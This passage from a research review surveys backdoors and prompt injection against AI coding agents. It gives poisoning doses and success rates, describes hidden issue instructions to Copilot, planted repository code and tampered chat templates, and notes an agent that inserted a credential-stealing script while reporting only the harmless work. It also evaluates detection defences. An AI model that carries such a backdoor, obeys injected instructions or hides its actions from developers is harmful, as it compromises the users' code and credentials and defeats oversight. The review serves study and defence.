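| 0.6B | 15 | 2,500 | 0.003 | 0.1 |
| 0.6B | 15 | 250 | 0.0003 | 0.0 |

The 1.4 percent figure for 2,500 documents means the payload appeared at least once for 14 of 1,000 prompts. It never appeared for the same tasks without the trigger, so a trace of the backdoor survived. However, the payload appeared in only 0.07 percent of individual attempts.

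The other rows show that a single run can establish little. In the 4B model, 50,000 documents did slightly worse than 2,500. Those 50,000 documents gave 20.8 percent in the 1.7B model but only 0.8 percent in the 4B model. These results don't fit the idea that the number of documents needed is the same for all model sizes, or the idea that bigger models are more vulnerable. The most likely explanation is chance variation between runs.

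None of Hu and colleagues' five runs with 250 poisoned documents produced the payload, including three that used the ordinary path. Document length may explain why this differs from Souly and colleagues' result. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens, for a total of about 420,000, nearly as many as the 500,000 in Hu and colleagues' 2,500 documents. The agent backdoor therefore needed ten times as many documents to have a detectable effect, but about the same number of tokens.

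### 161 fine-tuning runs

Pallakonda and colleagues have studied most thoroughly how much poisoned data a tool-call backdoor needs. They fine-tuned a 4B model 161 times, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned conversations and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. They counted a backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90 percent of triggered requests. The trigger was the date, so they didn't test repository content either.

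No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met that standard, even when nearly half of the data was poisoned. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. They conclude that success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data.

Their evidence is better for the first half of that conclusion than for the second. They say that grouping the runs by share shows no steady trend, but installation rose from 0 of 18 runs in the lowest group to 4 of 4 in the highest, with one dip in between. This doesn't prove that share matters, because runs with a high share usually had many poisoned examples too. They also varied the clean data only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the Llama experiment.

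Above the minimum amount of poison, attack success still varied widely by chance. Four runs used 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples and differed only in their random seed, but their attack success rates were 99.7, 99.6, 88.6 and 23.1 percent. The training loss, which measures how well a model fits its training data, was almost the same in all four, so a developer who unknowingly trained on such data could not have told from the loss whether the model had learned the backdoor.

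An attacker also needs the backdoor to stay quiet without its trigger. As mentioned earlier, it usually failed to when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones. Pallakonda and colleagues therefore describe a window for the attacker, with enough poison to install the backdoor but no more poison than clean data. Their results by amount of clean data suggest a different rule:

| Clean examples | Installed backdoors | With a false-trigger rate of 2% or less | Median false-trigger rate (%) |
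|---|---|---|---|
| 795 | 11 | 0 | 94 |
| 1,193 | 10 | 1 | 86 |
| 1,591 | 7 | 3 | 13 |
| 1,988 | 7 | 6 | 0.5 |
| 2,386 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 3,181 | 23 | 23 | 0.3 |

In runs with at least 1,988 clean examples, 34 of 35 backdoors stayed conditional, compared with 4 of 28 in runs with fewer. Splitting the runs by whether poison outnumbered clean data separates them less cleanly, with 31 of 36 conditional in one group and 7 of 27 in the other. Perhaps the model needs about 2,000 examples of normal behaviour to learn when not to activate the backdoor, whatever the ratio. But a threshold chosen after seeing the results will fit them better than it fits new data, so a new set of runs with far more of both kinds of data would be a fairer test.

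### When a 50 percent poison rate means 25 percent

To compare the poison rates of Syros and colleagues with those of other studies, we need the poisoned fraction of everything the model trains on. If $\rho$ is their stated rate, relative to the clean traces, and $\rho_{\text{cf}}$ is the number of clean counterfactuals per poisoned trace, that fraction is

$$p_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\rho}{1 + (1 + \rho_{\text{cf}})\,\rho}$$

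At the stated rate of 50 percent, there are about 2,400 clean traces, 1,200 poisoned ones and 1,200 counterfactuals:

$$p_{\text{eff}} = \frac{0.5}{1 + 2 \times 0.5} = \frac{1{,}200}{4{,}800} = 25\%$$

Similarly, a stated 25 percent is really 16.7 percent, and a stated 10 percent is 8.3 percent. These are fractions of traces. The fraction of tokens could be quite different, because training scores only what the agent writes after the trigger in a poisoned trace, but everything the agent writes in an ordinary clean trace.

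### Comparing doses across studies

The table below includes the customer-service experiment by Boisvert and colleagues, described earlier. The doses listed are those the researchers tried, and smaller ones might also work.

| Study and payload | Training stage | Dose and unit | Share, and of what | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, gibberish | Pretraining, then clean chat training | About 1 million tokens | 0.001% of tokens | Attack persists |
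| Souly and colleagues, gibberish | Pretraining only | 250 documents | 0.00016% of tokens (13B model) | Attack works, but not with 100 documents |
| Souly and colleagues, switch to German | Fine-tuning | 50 to 90 question-answer pairs | 0.05 to 9% of pairs | Above 80% |
| Hu and colleagues, malicious command, path trigger | Pretraining, then clean agent training | 500,000 documents | 0.1% of tokens | 50.9% per attempt |
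| Hu and colleagues, malicious command, rare string | Pretraining, then clean agent training | 2,500 documents | 0.0005% of tokens | 0.07% per attempt |
| Boisvert and colleagues, data leak | Fine-tuning | 100 conversations | 2.5% relative to clean conversations | 97% |
| Pallakonda and colleagues, data leak | Fine-tuning | 750 conversations | Up to 49% of conversations | No run with fewer reached 90% |
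| Syros and colleagues, three harmful calls | Fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning | 1,200 traces | 25% of traces | 84 to 95% in new repositories |

Syros and colleagues warn against comparing their results with Hu and colleagues' by the share of data poisoned, which would make pretraining look hundreds of times easier to poison than fine-tuning. The poisoned 0.1 percent of the pretraining corpus was half a million documents, while the poisoned 25 percent of the fine-tuning data was 1,200 traces. The raw counts aren't comparable either, because a 200-token web page and a complete coding session are very different training examples.

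The standards of success differ just as much. Pallakonda and colleagues' run at 88.6 percent counts as a failure under a 90 percent standard, while Hu and colleagues describe a backdoor as persisting when it fires on 1.4 percent of prompts within 32 attempts. Even Hu and colleagues' best average for single attempts would fall short of 90 percent.

The finding that 250 documents can make a model output gibberish does not show that 250 documents can backdoor a coding agent. A malicious command has to contain the attacker's exact address, while any random text counts as gibberish. The gibberish models were also tested right after pretraining, whereas Hu and colleagues' models went through three more stages of training before testing.

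The figure of 750 is not a general minimum for fine-tuning either, since Boisvert and colleagues needed only 100 conversations. Their trigger was a long, distinctive passage, which a model may learn more easily than one particular year among several. The learning rate could also explain part of the difference, as it did for GPT-3.5. The minimum dose also depends on where the attacker needs the backdoor to work, since Syros and colleagues' lowest doses sometimes worked on familiar tasks but never in new repositories.

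It is not known whether an agent backdoor planted in pretraining depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the corpus, and the answer affects how many poisoned web pages an attacker would have to post. If the number matters, Hu and colleagues' 500,000 documents might be enough for a corpus of any size, but if the share matters, a 10-trillion-token corpus would require about 50 million documents of the same length. To find out, researchers would have to vary the number of documents and the size of the corpus separately, with several runs of each combination. Pretraining one of the 4B models took four and a half days on 16 high-end processors, which helps explain why Hu and colleagues ran each of the smaller doses only once.

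## What a trained backdoor adds to prompt injection

In the experiments so far, a reliable tool-call backdoor required between about a hundred and several thousand poisoned examples. An attacker would also have to get someone to use the resulting model. An attacker who can already write to the victim's repository has an easier option, which is to put instructions there for an unmodified agent. It is therefore reasonable to ask why anyone would poison training.

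### Steering an agent without changing its model

GitHub's Copilot coding agent writes a pull request (a proposed change) when a maintainer assigns it an issue, and on a public project any user can file an issue. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection engineering for attackers*, which the security company published in August 2025, turns this arrangement against a small web application that the company had built as a target:

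1. The attacker files a reasonable request for Spanish and French translations. The issue also contains instructions that GitHub's page does not display but that Copilot receives.
2. The maintainer sees an ordinary request and assigns it to Copilot.
3. Copilot adds the translations. It also follows the hidden instructions, which make it replace one of the project's dependencies with a malicious version and say nothing about it.
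4. The maintainer merges the pull request. Once the new version is running, the attacker can execute commands on its server.

The malicious change is in a lock file, a long, automatically generated list of exact package versions that reviewers seldom read. Trail of Bits gives one worked example but no success rate, so we know the attack can work but not how often.

Peng, Song and colleagues (2026) measured a similar attack, FCV-Attack, in *When "Correct" Is Not Safe*. They took SWE-bench bug reports that an agent could already solve and added a suggestion to each that read like a fellow developer's advice but would introduce a security flaw if followed. An attack succeeded only if the agent fixed the bug, passed all the tests and included the flaw. The attacker had one attempt and no access to the model. The table gives the range of success rates across 12 combinations of agent and model.

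| Suggested flaw | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Writing sensitive data where outsiders can read it | 15.0 | 56.3 |
| Putting users' text into web pages unchecked | 0 | 27.4 |
| Running users' input as code | 0 | 13.8 |
| Allowing injected database commands | 0 | 2.8 |

The 56.3 percent came from the open-source agent SWE-Agent running Claude Sonnet 4. Without the added suggestion, only 0.9 percent of attempts by the same agent and model produced a working patch with any of the four flaws. The 56.3 percent applies to only one type of flaw, which Peng and colleagues think works best because agents often add logging to help with debugging, so a suggestion to log a little more looks harmless. The exact rates are uncertain because the language model that judged whether each patch contained the flaw was also one of the four models under attack.

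An injection can also leave the agent's earlier steps looking normal. In one test, Peng and colleagues put the tampered issue at the start of the context, followed by the recorded steps of a clean session, and had the model write only the final patch. One model, Kimi K2, still included the logging flaw 47.5 percent of the time, compared with 54.2 percent when it worked from the tampered issue throughout. They attribute this to contamination of the model's internal state, but a simpler explanation is that the tampered issue was still in the context when the model wrote the patch.

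### Planting code instead of instructions

An attacker who can change the repository's code doesn't have to persuade the model of anything. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called CIPR from 20 real repositories in four programming languages. In each repository they hid code that sends a secret to an outside server, then gave the repositories to Codex running GPT-5.4. They varied the task, the wording of the request and the agent's standing instructions over 1,920 runs.

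The user's task had the largest effect on the leak rate. The secret leaked in 45.5 percent of runs when the user asked the agent to run the tests, 24.9 percent when asked to set up the project, 14.8 percent when asked to add a feature and 8.6 percent when asked to fix a bug. Zhu and colleagues explain that an agent setting up a project inspects the configuration files, whereas an agent running tests treats the test files simply as tools. Adding security rules to the agent's instructions produced more warnings but did not clearly reduce leaks, often because the warning came after the code had run.

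*Trojan Horse* describes TrojanForge, a system that automates the attacker's work. It records which code an agent reaches during a normal task, chooses the places that a reviewing agent finds least suspicious, and revises the attack's disguise whenever the target agent notices something wrong. It succeeded against 71.6 percent of its targets across four harnesses. The rate was 96 percent when the goal was to insert a backdoor into the program's code and about 55 percent when it was to steal or destroy data.

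These rates depend on repeated attempts, about seven per target on average. The 384 successful repositories became a benchmark. They worked less often on agents they had not been tuned against, succeeding 36 percent of the time for code backdoors and 59 percent for data theft. An attacker who doesn't know which agent the victim uses should expect rates closer to these.

CIPR and TrojanForge test whether an agent notices malicious code before running it, not whether it obeys hostile instructions. A person who ran the same poisoned tests by hand would also have leaked the secret. This supports the sceptic, since an attacker may not need a backdoored model or even one that obeys hostile instructions.

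Attackers already use this route. In June 2026, a worm called Miasma got into dozens of Microsoft's GitHub repositories. According to Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials*, it was notable for reaching its victims through AI coding tools instead of a poisoned package. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* names Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor and VS Code as the tools that ran the planted step. VS Code is a code editor, so the attack may not have depended on fooling a language model.

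Many developers use agents built on closed models, whose weights an outsider can't replace with a malicious checkpoint. An outsider can already attack these agents by planting instructions in a repository issue, but to backdoor the model they would have to poison the company's own training data, which is much harder to do reliably.

### Triggers that contain no instruction

Unlike a prompt injection, a backdoor trigger need not contain an instruction. It can be a date, a formatting style or the path of a Linux kernel file, which a filter that searches the input for hostile instructions would miss.

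Boisvert and colleagues found some evidence for this when they ran four filter models over their poisoned web-browsing data. AprielGuard flagged 69.3 percent of the samples whose trigger was an injected instruction, but only 3.2 percent of those whose trigger was an innocuous passage. The other three filters caught fewer than 8 percent of either kind, so removing the instruction could help the attacker little against them. These filters were screening training data, but a filter on an agent's live input would be screening the same text.

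The same study contains the most direct comparison of an injection with a backdoor. As described earlier, Boisvert and colleagues used hostile text to trick a teacher model, then trained a student on the teacher's traces. They showed that text to the student both before and after the training:

| Benchmark | Attack success before training (%) | Attack success after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench (customer service) | 17 | 100 |
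| WebArena (websites) | 41 | 91.65 |

We can write the contribution of the poisoned training as a difference. For a text $x$ that the agent reads, with $\theta$ the original weights and $\theta'$ the poisoned ones,

$$\Delta(x) = \Pr[\text{payload} \mid x, \theta'] - \Pr[\text{payload} \mid x, \theta]$$

This gives 83 points on τ-Bench and about 51 on WebArena. For a trigger that contains no instruction, the second term should be close to zero, because a date alone would not normally lead an unmodified model to upload anyone's keys. Nearly all of the attack's success would then come from the backdoor.

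The 83- and 51-point increases may overstate the effect of the poison, because the training also taught the students to perform their tasks. The WebArena student had completed almost no tasks beforehand, so some of the increase may come from learning to make tool calls properly. A student trained on the same traces with the poisoned ones removed would have been a better comparison. The agents also weren't writing code, and because the trigger was itself an instruction, the comparison doesn't cover triggers that a filter would miss.

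### What each attacker has to control

The biggest difference is probably that a backdoor can work without the attacker having access to anything the agent reads. A model trained to react to the date or a common file path could leak secrets from a company whose repositories are private and whose staff review every change. An outsider would struggle to get an injected instruction in front of an agent there.

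This advantage disappears when the attacker has to plant the trigger, as with the artificial keyword in *Kerkoporta*. But a keyword is short enough to fit in a file name, unlike a persuasive paragraph, and a reviewer who noticed the keyword could not tell what it does.

A backdoor also outlasts any one repository, while injections and planted code can become less effective as developers release better models. *Trojan Horse* found that poisoned repositories succeeded 55.7 percent of the time against GLM-5.2 and 28.4 percent against its successor, GLM-5.3. However, DeepSeek's V4-Pro resisted them no better than the smaller V4-Flash. An attacker who relies on the repository alone still has to keep adapting to new models, while the publisher of a backdoored checkpoint decides how it behaves and doesn't have to change it.

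Training a backdoor is not necessarily expensive, either. The Linux-kernel backdoors cost about $30 each. The blogger slabb reports in *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU* that the company ProjectDiscovery spent less than $50 to make a 7-billion-parameter model steal credentials when a coding agent encountered one phrase. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a method that edits fewer than ten neurons. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that this method, called Lazarus, requires no retraining. A malicious publisher would probably find it harder to persuade people to use the model than to create the backdoor.

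### A tampered chat template

An attacker can also change how a downloaded model behaves without touching its weights, by editing its chat template. This is a small program that turns a conversation into the single text the model receives and marks who said what. GGUF, a popular file format for running models on one's own computer, stores the template in the same file as the weights. Volunteers produce many GGUF files by compressing and republishing models that companies have released.

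Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, added fewer than ten lines to such templates. Let $T$ be the original template, $m$ the conversation, $m_u$ the user's latest message, $\tau$ a trigger phrase and $\pi$ a hidden instruction. The altered template $T'$ produces

$$T'(m) = \begin{cases} \pi \text{ followed by } T(m) & \text{if } \tau \text{ appears in } m_u \\ T(m) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

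The formula resembles the one for a trained backdoor, but here a line of code contains the condition. Text similar to the trigger therefore never activates the backdoor, and without the trigger the model receives exactly the text it would have received from the original template. The attacker risks detection, however, because anyone who compares the template with the official one can see the extra lines.

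Fogel and colleagues altered the template of CodeScout-14B and ran the model in OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. The trigger was an ordinary request to get an application ready for release. In five runs without the trigger, the agent built a web application and the researchers found nothing wrong in the files. In five runs with it, the agent did the preparation work but also made the application load a script from the attacker's server. The agent told the developer only about the preparation work. When someone opened the finished application, the script stole login credentials, including a token that gave access to the developer's own environment.

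Five runs can't establish a precise rate, since a model that complied only 55 percent of the time would still comply in all five about one time in 20. Larger tests on general agent benchmarks gave mixed results. On AgentDojo, the hidden instruction succeeded 69 percent of the time with GPT-OSS-20B, 61 percent with an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model and 19 percent with Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, the rate was at most 0.8 percent. The attack doesn't change the model's weights, so it can work only as well as the model follows instructions.

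The OpenHands trigger was in the user's request, so repository content did not trigger the backdoor. But in a separate test with a shopping agent, the trigger was the card-number fields on a checkout page, which the agent encountered during its task. A template that checked for a phrase in a file or test log would presumably work the same way, although Fogel and colleagues did not try this with a coding agent.

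The following table sets the different attacks side by side.

| Attack | What the attacker must control | What an inspector could find |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Text that the agent reads | The instruction |
| Planted code | Code that the agent runs | The malicious code |
| Tampered chat template | The model file that the victim downloads | Extra lines in the template |
| Trained backdoor, planted trigger | The model or its training data, and some text that the agent reads | A cue with no visible purpose |
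| Trained backdoor, natural trigger | The model or its training data | Nothing unusual in the repository |

### Has anyone found a real one?

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public, confirmed case of someone planting a backdoor of this kind in a released coding model. The known examples come from researchers. For example, Fogel and colleagues uploaded several models with tampered templates to Hugging Face, whose security scans raised no warning, and then removed them. *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Microsoft had not seen attackers use its neuron-editing technique, but that is only one technique.

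The lack of known cases is weak evidence that there are none, because a good backdoor passes ordinary tests and few users look for one. Banerjee points out that nobody hears about the most successful sabotage, since victims don't like to admit they were compromised and attackers have no reason to advertise. Still, there are public traces of attacks through repositories but not of attacks through model weights, so for now the sceptic is right that a developer is more likely to meet a repository attack.

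### Less secure code for some customers

The closest reports to a real case concern Chinese models that write worse code for certain customers. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested the full DeepSeek-R1 model on 50 coding tasks, changing only the description of the customer in the system prompt. It used 121 versions of the description and collected five answers to each prompt. Vulnerable code appeared in 19 percent of answers when no customer was named and in 27.2 percent when the customer was an industrial control system based in Tibet.

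That is a rise of 8.2 percentage points, or about 43 percent in relative terms. It seems to be the largest of the 120 comparisons, and some of it may be luck. Each version produced only 250 answers, so chance alone could put the highest of 120 versions roughly 6 points above the baseline. But CrowdStrike also found significant increases for other references to Tibet, the Uyghurs and the Falun Gong religious movement, and luck is a less likely explanation for several increases on one political theme than for a single high number.

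Even if the pattern is real, it doesn't show that anyone intended it. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to follow the state's political line, and training the model to comply could have taught it to associate these groups with bad things in general. Worse code might then be a side effect of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training changes a model's behaviour in unrelated areas. The model also refused 45 percent of coding requests for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning, which is independent evidence that training changed how it responds to the name.

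The flaws don't look like the work of a competent saboteur, who would want code that runs and contains a flaw they know how to exploit. In CrowdStrike's main example, the task called for PHP, but the code was not valid PHP. The trigger was also unreliable. Nearly three-quarters of the answers for the Tibetan customer contained no serious vulnerability, while the deliberately trained Linux-kernel models added their extra line every time. This doesn't rule out intent, because a patient attacker might prefer a small statistical shift that is easy to deny. Investigators would need evidence of how the model came to behave this way to establish intent, such as training examples that pair these groups with insecure code.

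A similar finding appeared in October 2026. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reports that applications written by Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder were 19 percent more likely to be hackable when the customer was a US defence contractor than when it was a Chinese one. The company Hirundo produced the figure and gives its own account in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026). Hirundo then altered the model to remove its alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and the difference disappeared.

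Luria reasonably presents this as proof that the problem is in the weights, but it doesn't show how the problem got there. If the insecure code was a side effect of political training, undoing that training should remove it. But altering how the model handles political concepts might also have removed a backdoor that someone had planted to respond to those concepts. Hirundo publishes the altered model and has a commercial interest in the result.

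## Detecting, removing and containing backdoors

A developer who buys training traces can screen them before training on them. Someone who downloads a finished model can inspect its weights but usually not its training data, and someone who only runs an agent may see only its actions. Researchers have proposed defences for all three cases but have rarely tested them on triggers in a repository, so most of the results below apply only indirectly to coding agents.

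A detector's detection rate is the share of malicious items it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items it flags.

### Screening the training traces

Boisvert and colleagues tested four guardrail models on their poisoned web traces. A defender needs only the data to run these models. The full results also cover customer-service conversations. Each cell gives the detection rate, then the false-alarm rate, in percent.

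| Guardrail model | Web traces, edited by attacker | Customer service, edited by attacker | Web traces, hostile environment | Customer service, hostile environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.9 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.9 |
| AprielGuard | 3.2 / 0.6 | 4.3 / 6.3 | 69.3 / 0.0 | 9.7 / 6.5 |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0 / 0.8 | 0.0 / 0.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5 / 9.3 | 7.8 / 51.8 | 6.6 / 6.0 | 20.8 / 50.3 |

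No model detected more than 7.8 percent of the poisoned traces that the attacker had edited directly. The model that detected 7.8 percent also flagged over half of the harmless conversations, because customer-service records are full of addresses and card numbers.

AprielGuard's 69.3 percent detection rate with no false alarms is useful, but it would still miss about 381 of the 1,242 poisoned web traces (the paper says 372). Boisvert and colleagues argue that this is enough for an attack. However, their web backdoor with a different trigger began to work at 225 samples and was reliable at 454, and the number of missed traces falls between the two. They didn't train a model on the filtered data, so we don't know how well a backdoor trained on the remaining traces would work.

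For customer service, they estimate that the strictest filter would leave 158 of 200 poisoned conversations in the data. This estimate counts a poisoned conversation as detected only if the filter flagged the correct turn. Discarding every conversation with any flag would remove more of the poisoned conversations, but also half of the good data.

The guardrails probably did badly because sending data to a server is not harmful in itself. Agents do it all the time, so a filter can recognise a theft only by comparing the tool call with what the user asked for.

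### Inspecting weights and activations

The team that built the Adidas-buying agent in 2024 tried DAN, a detector designed for text classifiers. It needs access to the model's activations and a set of clean examples. It measures how far the activations $h$ for one of the agent's thoughts lie from the clean average $\mu$, taking into account how much clean activations normally vary ($\Sigma$):

$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)}$$

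The team set the alarm threshold so that DAN would wrongly reject 5 percent of clean examples. At that threshold, DAN missed every attack with a trigger in an observation, even when the team specified which step to check. It also missed 83 to 96 percent of attacks with a trigger in the request. According to the team, DAN misses these attacks because the malicious part is a short phrase in a long thought, so it barely changes the overall measurement.

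Boisvert and colleagues tested a newer method, Watch the Weights. It requires the weights from before and after fine-tuning, and starts from the difference between them:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{fine-tuned}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

The method finds the main directions of this change, then measures how strongly the model's activations line up with them on clean data to set a normal range. It flags any later task that falls outside that range. In these tests it caught every attack, but it also flagged 97 percent of harmless customer-service tasks. It flagged every harmless web task too, so its alarms could not distinguish attacks from harmless tasks there.

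The researchers blame these results on the data they used to define the normal range. For customer service, that data was mostly general tool-calling examples, which made airline bookings look abnormal. This explanation may be right, but the data for web tasks came from the same simulated websites as the test, and the method did no better there. A user who downloads a model without its training data would find it at least as hard to choose suitable data.

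#### Lessons from TrojAI

The largest programme on detecting backdoors was TrojAI, which IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started in 2020. Research teams submitted detectors, and independent evaluators ran them on models the teams had not seen. The programme's final report is *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026).

Weight analysis and trigger inversion did best. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast, but it became less effective as models grew. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the bad behaviour. It was arguably the programme's most successful approach, but it takes a lot of computation, and Reese and colleagues consider the number of possible text inputs too large for it to work on today's big language models. They point out that a trigger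 can also be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. A coding style or the identity of a project would pose the same problem.

The programme also tested probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. Anthropic researchers had proposed probes for catching sleeper agents in 2024. The TrojAI evaluators trained theirs on 40 language models with fixed trigger phrases. They averaged the activations for inputs where the backdoor was active, averaged them for the other inputs, and used the difference as a direction $w$:

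$$w = \bar h_{\text{active}} - \bar h_{\text{inactive}}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = w \cdot h$$

A high score means the backdoor is probably about to act. The evaluators measured how often an active case scored higher than an inactive one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.935 at each model's best layer.

The probes scored 0.998 on average when training had placed the payload directly after the trigger, but 0.865 when the payload could come anywhere after it. The second figure is probably more relevant to coding agents, which may read the date at the start of a session and make the malicious call much later.

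The evaluators needed examples containing the trigger to train these probes, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't build the same ones. The experiment does show that probes can detect an active backdoor from a model's activations.

Another TrojAI experiment suggests that testing on very reliable backdoors can make detectors look more accurate than they are. Four detectors had perfect scores on language models whose backdoors worked more than 95 percent of the time. On 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the worst of the four did little better than guessing. In an earlier round with question-answering models, most detectors lost only a little accuracy, so the problem may not be general.

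False alarms were also a persistent problem, because clean models learn accidental shortcuts that resemble backdoors. The programme did not cover agents, or language models with more than about 7 billion parameters.

#### Comparing a model with a clean twin

Pallakonda and colleagues proposed a weight audit that a model hub could run. The hub fine-tunes the original model on harmless data with the suspect's training recipe, then checks whether the suspect has moved further from the original than this clean twin has. For each block of weights, the measure of movement is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

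$$D = \max_x \left| F_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x) - F_{\text{original}}(x) \right|$$

Here $F(x)$ is the share of weights with a value of at most $x$.

| Model | Clean twin, largest $D$ | Poisoned model, largest $D$ | Ratio | Ratio after equal training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 | 1.95 |
| 8B | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 | 1.25 |

In both cases, the poisoned model had moved further than its clean counterpart. But the clean 8B model had moved four times as far as the poisoned 4B model, so the distance is only useful when compared with that of a matching clean model.

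Making that twin would be difficult. Pallakonda and colleagues trained theirs on the attacker's data with the poisoned half removed, and no outsider would have that data. They acknowledge that a publisher could misstate the training recipe and that they haven't tested how close the match must be. They also trained only one clean twin of each size, so the normal variation between clean models is unknown.

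The audit may not be specific to malicious behaviour either. The poisoned models had learned an extra rule, and learning a harmless one might move the weights just as far. Training a second twin on a harmless rule would test this.

### Checking the agent's behaviour

Ordinary benchmarks do little to detect backdoors because they rarely contain the trigger, so a useful check has to examine individual actions. Pallakonda and colleagues compared poisoned models with clean counterparts on four tests of safety, bias and truthfulness. On the truthfulness test, the 8B models scored within 0.3 points of each other. On a test of whether models refuse the right requests, the poisoned models did better than the clean ones.

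#### Comparing the request, the plan and the action

Li and colleagues built ReAgent, a defence that looks for contradictions in what an agent does. It needs the user's request and the agent's thoughts and actions, but not the weights. It makes two checks:

1. At each step, it asks whether the action matches the thought before it.
2. After the task, it asks the model to work out from the thoughts what the user must have wanted, then compares the answer with the actual request.

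If a backdoored agent writes that it will search a file and then deletes files, the first check should catch it. If the agent also writes that it plans to delete files, the reconstructed request will mention deletion and the second check should catch it.

ReAgent uses the suspect model itself as the judge. Each table cell shows the share of attacks ReAgent missed and its false-alarm rate, as ranges across three models.

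| Task | Payload in both thoughts and actions (%) | Payload in actions only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Command line | 24–30 missed, 4–5 false alarms | 24–47 missed, 3–6 false alarms |
| Database | 4–10 missed, 6–8 false alarms | 2–33 missed, 5–10 false alarms |
| Shopping | 12–37 missed, 16–24 false alarms | 10–48 missed, 12–22 false alarms |

These results are much better than those of the alternatives Li and colleagues tried. Rephrasing the user's request, for example, still let 46 to 99 percent of attacks succeed. Asking the judge to explain its decision also helped, cutting false alarms from 38 to 6 percent and missed attacks from 14 to 10 percent in one comparison.

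The second check, however, comes too late to prevent harm such as a deleted database or an uploaded key, so finding the contradiction helps only with the clean-up. The first check could block an action before it runs, but it can't catch a payload that the agent has announced in its thoughts.

ReAgent also has trouble detecting a payload that fits the user's request. Li and colleagues give the example of an agent that buys Adidas sneakers for someone who asked for sneakers. For a coding agent, the equivalent is a subtle security flaw in a function that the user asked it to write. The tests put every trigger in the user's request, so they don't show how well the method handles a trigger in a file or test log. The method also relies on a backdoored model still judging honestly, which a user cannot confirm.

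#### A separate model as the judge

Using a different model as the judge avoids that last problem. Boisvert and colleagues tried three versions of GPT-5 as the judge for their backdoored agents. Each cell gives the detection rate, then the false-alarm rate.

| Judge | Web tasks (%) | Customer-service tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 89.1 / 0 | 87.5 / 59.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 100 / 0 | 0 / 89.2 |
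| GPT-5 | 29.1 / 0 | 23.1 / 34.3 |

The smallest model did far better than the largest, and GPT-5 mini was perfect on one benchmark but useless on the other. Boisvert and colleagues conclude that a judge has to understand the context, because sending customer data somewhere is sometimes part of the job.

The judge's instructions may also explain part of the difference. Those for the web tasks included looking for attempts to send data out, while those for customer service did not, although the payload in both was data theft. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The results are a good reason to test a judge on the work it will supervise, but they provide little evidence of how well a carefully instructed judge could do.

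#### Sampling at high temperature

Pallakonda and colleagues found a way to expose their backdoor without knowing the trigger. It requires the weights and a way to recognise a malicious call. A language model gives every possible next token a score $z_i$, and a setting called the temperature, $T$, controls how these scores become probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely. At a temperature of 2, the poisoned models uploaded the user's settings on 2.1 to 4.1 percent of ordinary requests, compared with at most 0.6 percent when they always output the most likely token. Models fine-tuned only on clean data never uploaded them in 12,000 attempts at high temperature.

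In this test, the researchers searched the output for a payload they already knew. A real defender would have to recognise an unfamiliar payload among a lot of odd output. This may be feasible, because these models would produce roughly 60 to 120 malicious calls in 3,000 ordinary requests, and a reviewer would probably notice the same upload recurring. The method has not been tested on other payloads, and a backdoor with a different kind of trigger may leak less often.

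### Monitoring each tool call

The same team also built a monitor that examines each tool call before the harness runs it. The monitor works without access to the weights or knowledge of the trigger, so in principle it applies to triggers hidden in repositories as well as to date triggers.

The monitor has two stages. A small classifier reads only the call and rates it safe, warning or critical. If the rating is critical, a larger language model reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies the call. The team tested the monitor on 10,007 shell calls, of which 3,181 were malicious.

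| Version | Detection rate (%) | False-alarm rate (%) | Average delay per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100 | 16.35 | 4 ms |
| Classifier, then Qwen3.5-2B | 100 | 1.73 | 520 ms |
| Classifier, then GPT-5 nano | 100 | 0.67 | 1,990 ms |
| Classifier, then Qwen3.5-0.8B | 99.94 | 0.73 | 658 ms |

Pallakonda and colleagues recommend the second version. Adding the smallest judge made detection slightly worse because it approved two malicious calls that the classifier had flagged.

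The delay should be shorter in normal use. Almost a third of the test calls were malicious, which raised the share of all calls sent to the judge to 42.9 percent. Only 16.35 percent of legitimate calls were sent to it. With no attacks, the average delay for the recommended version would fall to about 200 milliseconds.

#### The cost of false alarms

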